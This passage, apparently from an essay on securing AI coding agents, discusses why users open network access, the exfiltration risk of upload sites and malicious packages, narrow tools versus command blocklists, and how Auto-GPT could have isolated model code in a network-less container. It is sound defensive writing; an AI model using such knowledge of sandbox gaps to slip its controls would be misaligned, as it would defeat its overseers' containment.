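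People loosen these defaults because the agent needs the network to install a missing package, look up documentation, publish changes or run a test that contacts a database. Every blocked attempt means another prompt or a failed task, so users are tempted to open access for the whole session. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered letting the agent use only trusted sources of code and documentation for sensitive actions, and judged that even this would make a coding agent significantly less useful. This restriction would also leave some risk, because a site that accepts uploads can receive stolen data, and a package from a well-known collection can be malicious.

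One recommendation is to replace general commands with narrow ones where possible. For example, the Unix `find` command can also run a program on every file it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should get a tool that only searches. This is sounder than Auto-GPT's lists of forbidden commands because it removes the dangerous option rather than trying to filter it out.

Auto-GPT could have had much of this protection in 2023. When it ran directly on the host, it already started a temporary container for the model's Python code, and Docker could create such a container without network access. The framework could still have browsed the web from outside the container. The model's programs could then have done calculations and processed files but not downloaded anything, which would have ruled out some of the research and software projects that people installed Auto-GPT to attempt.
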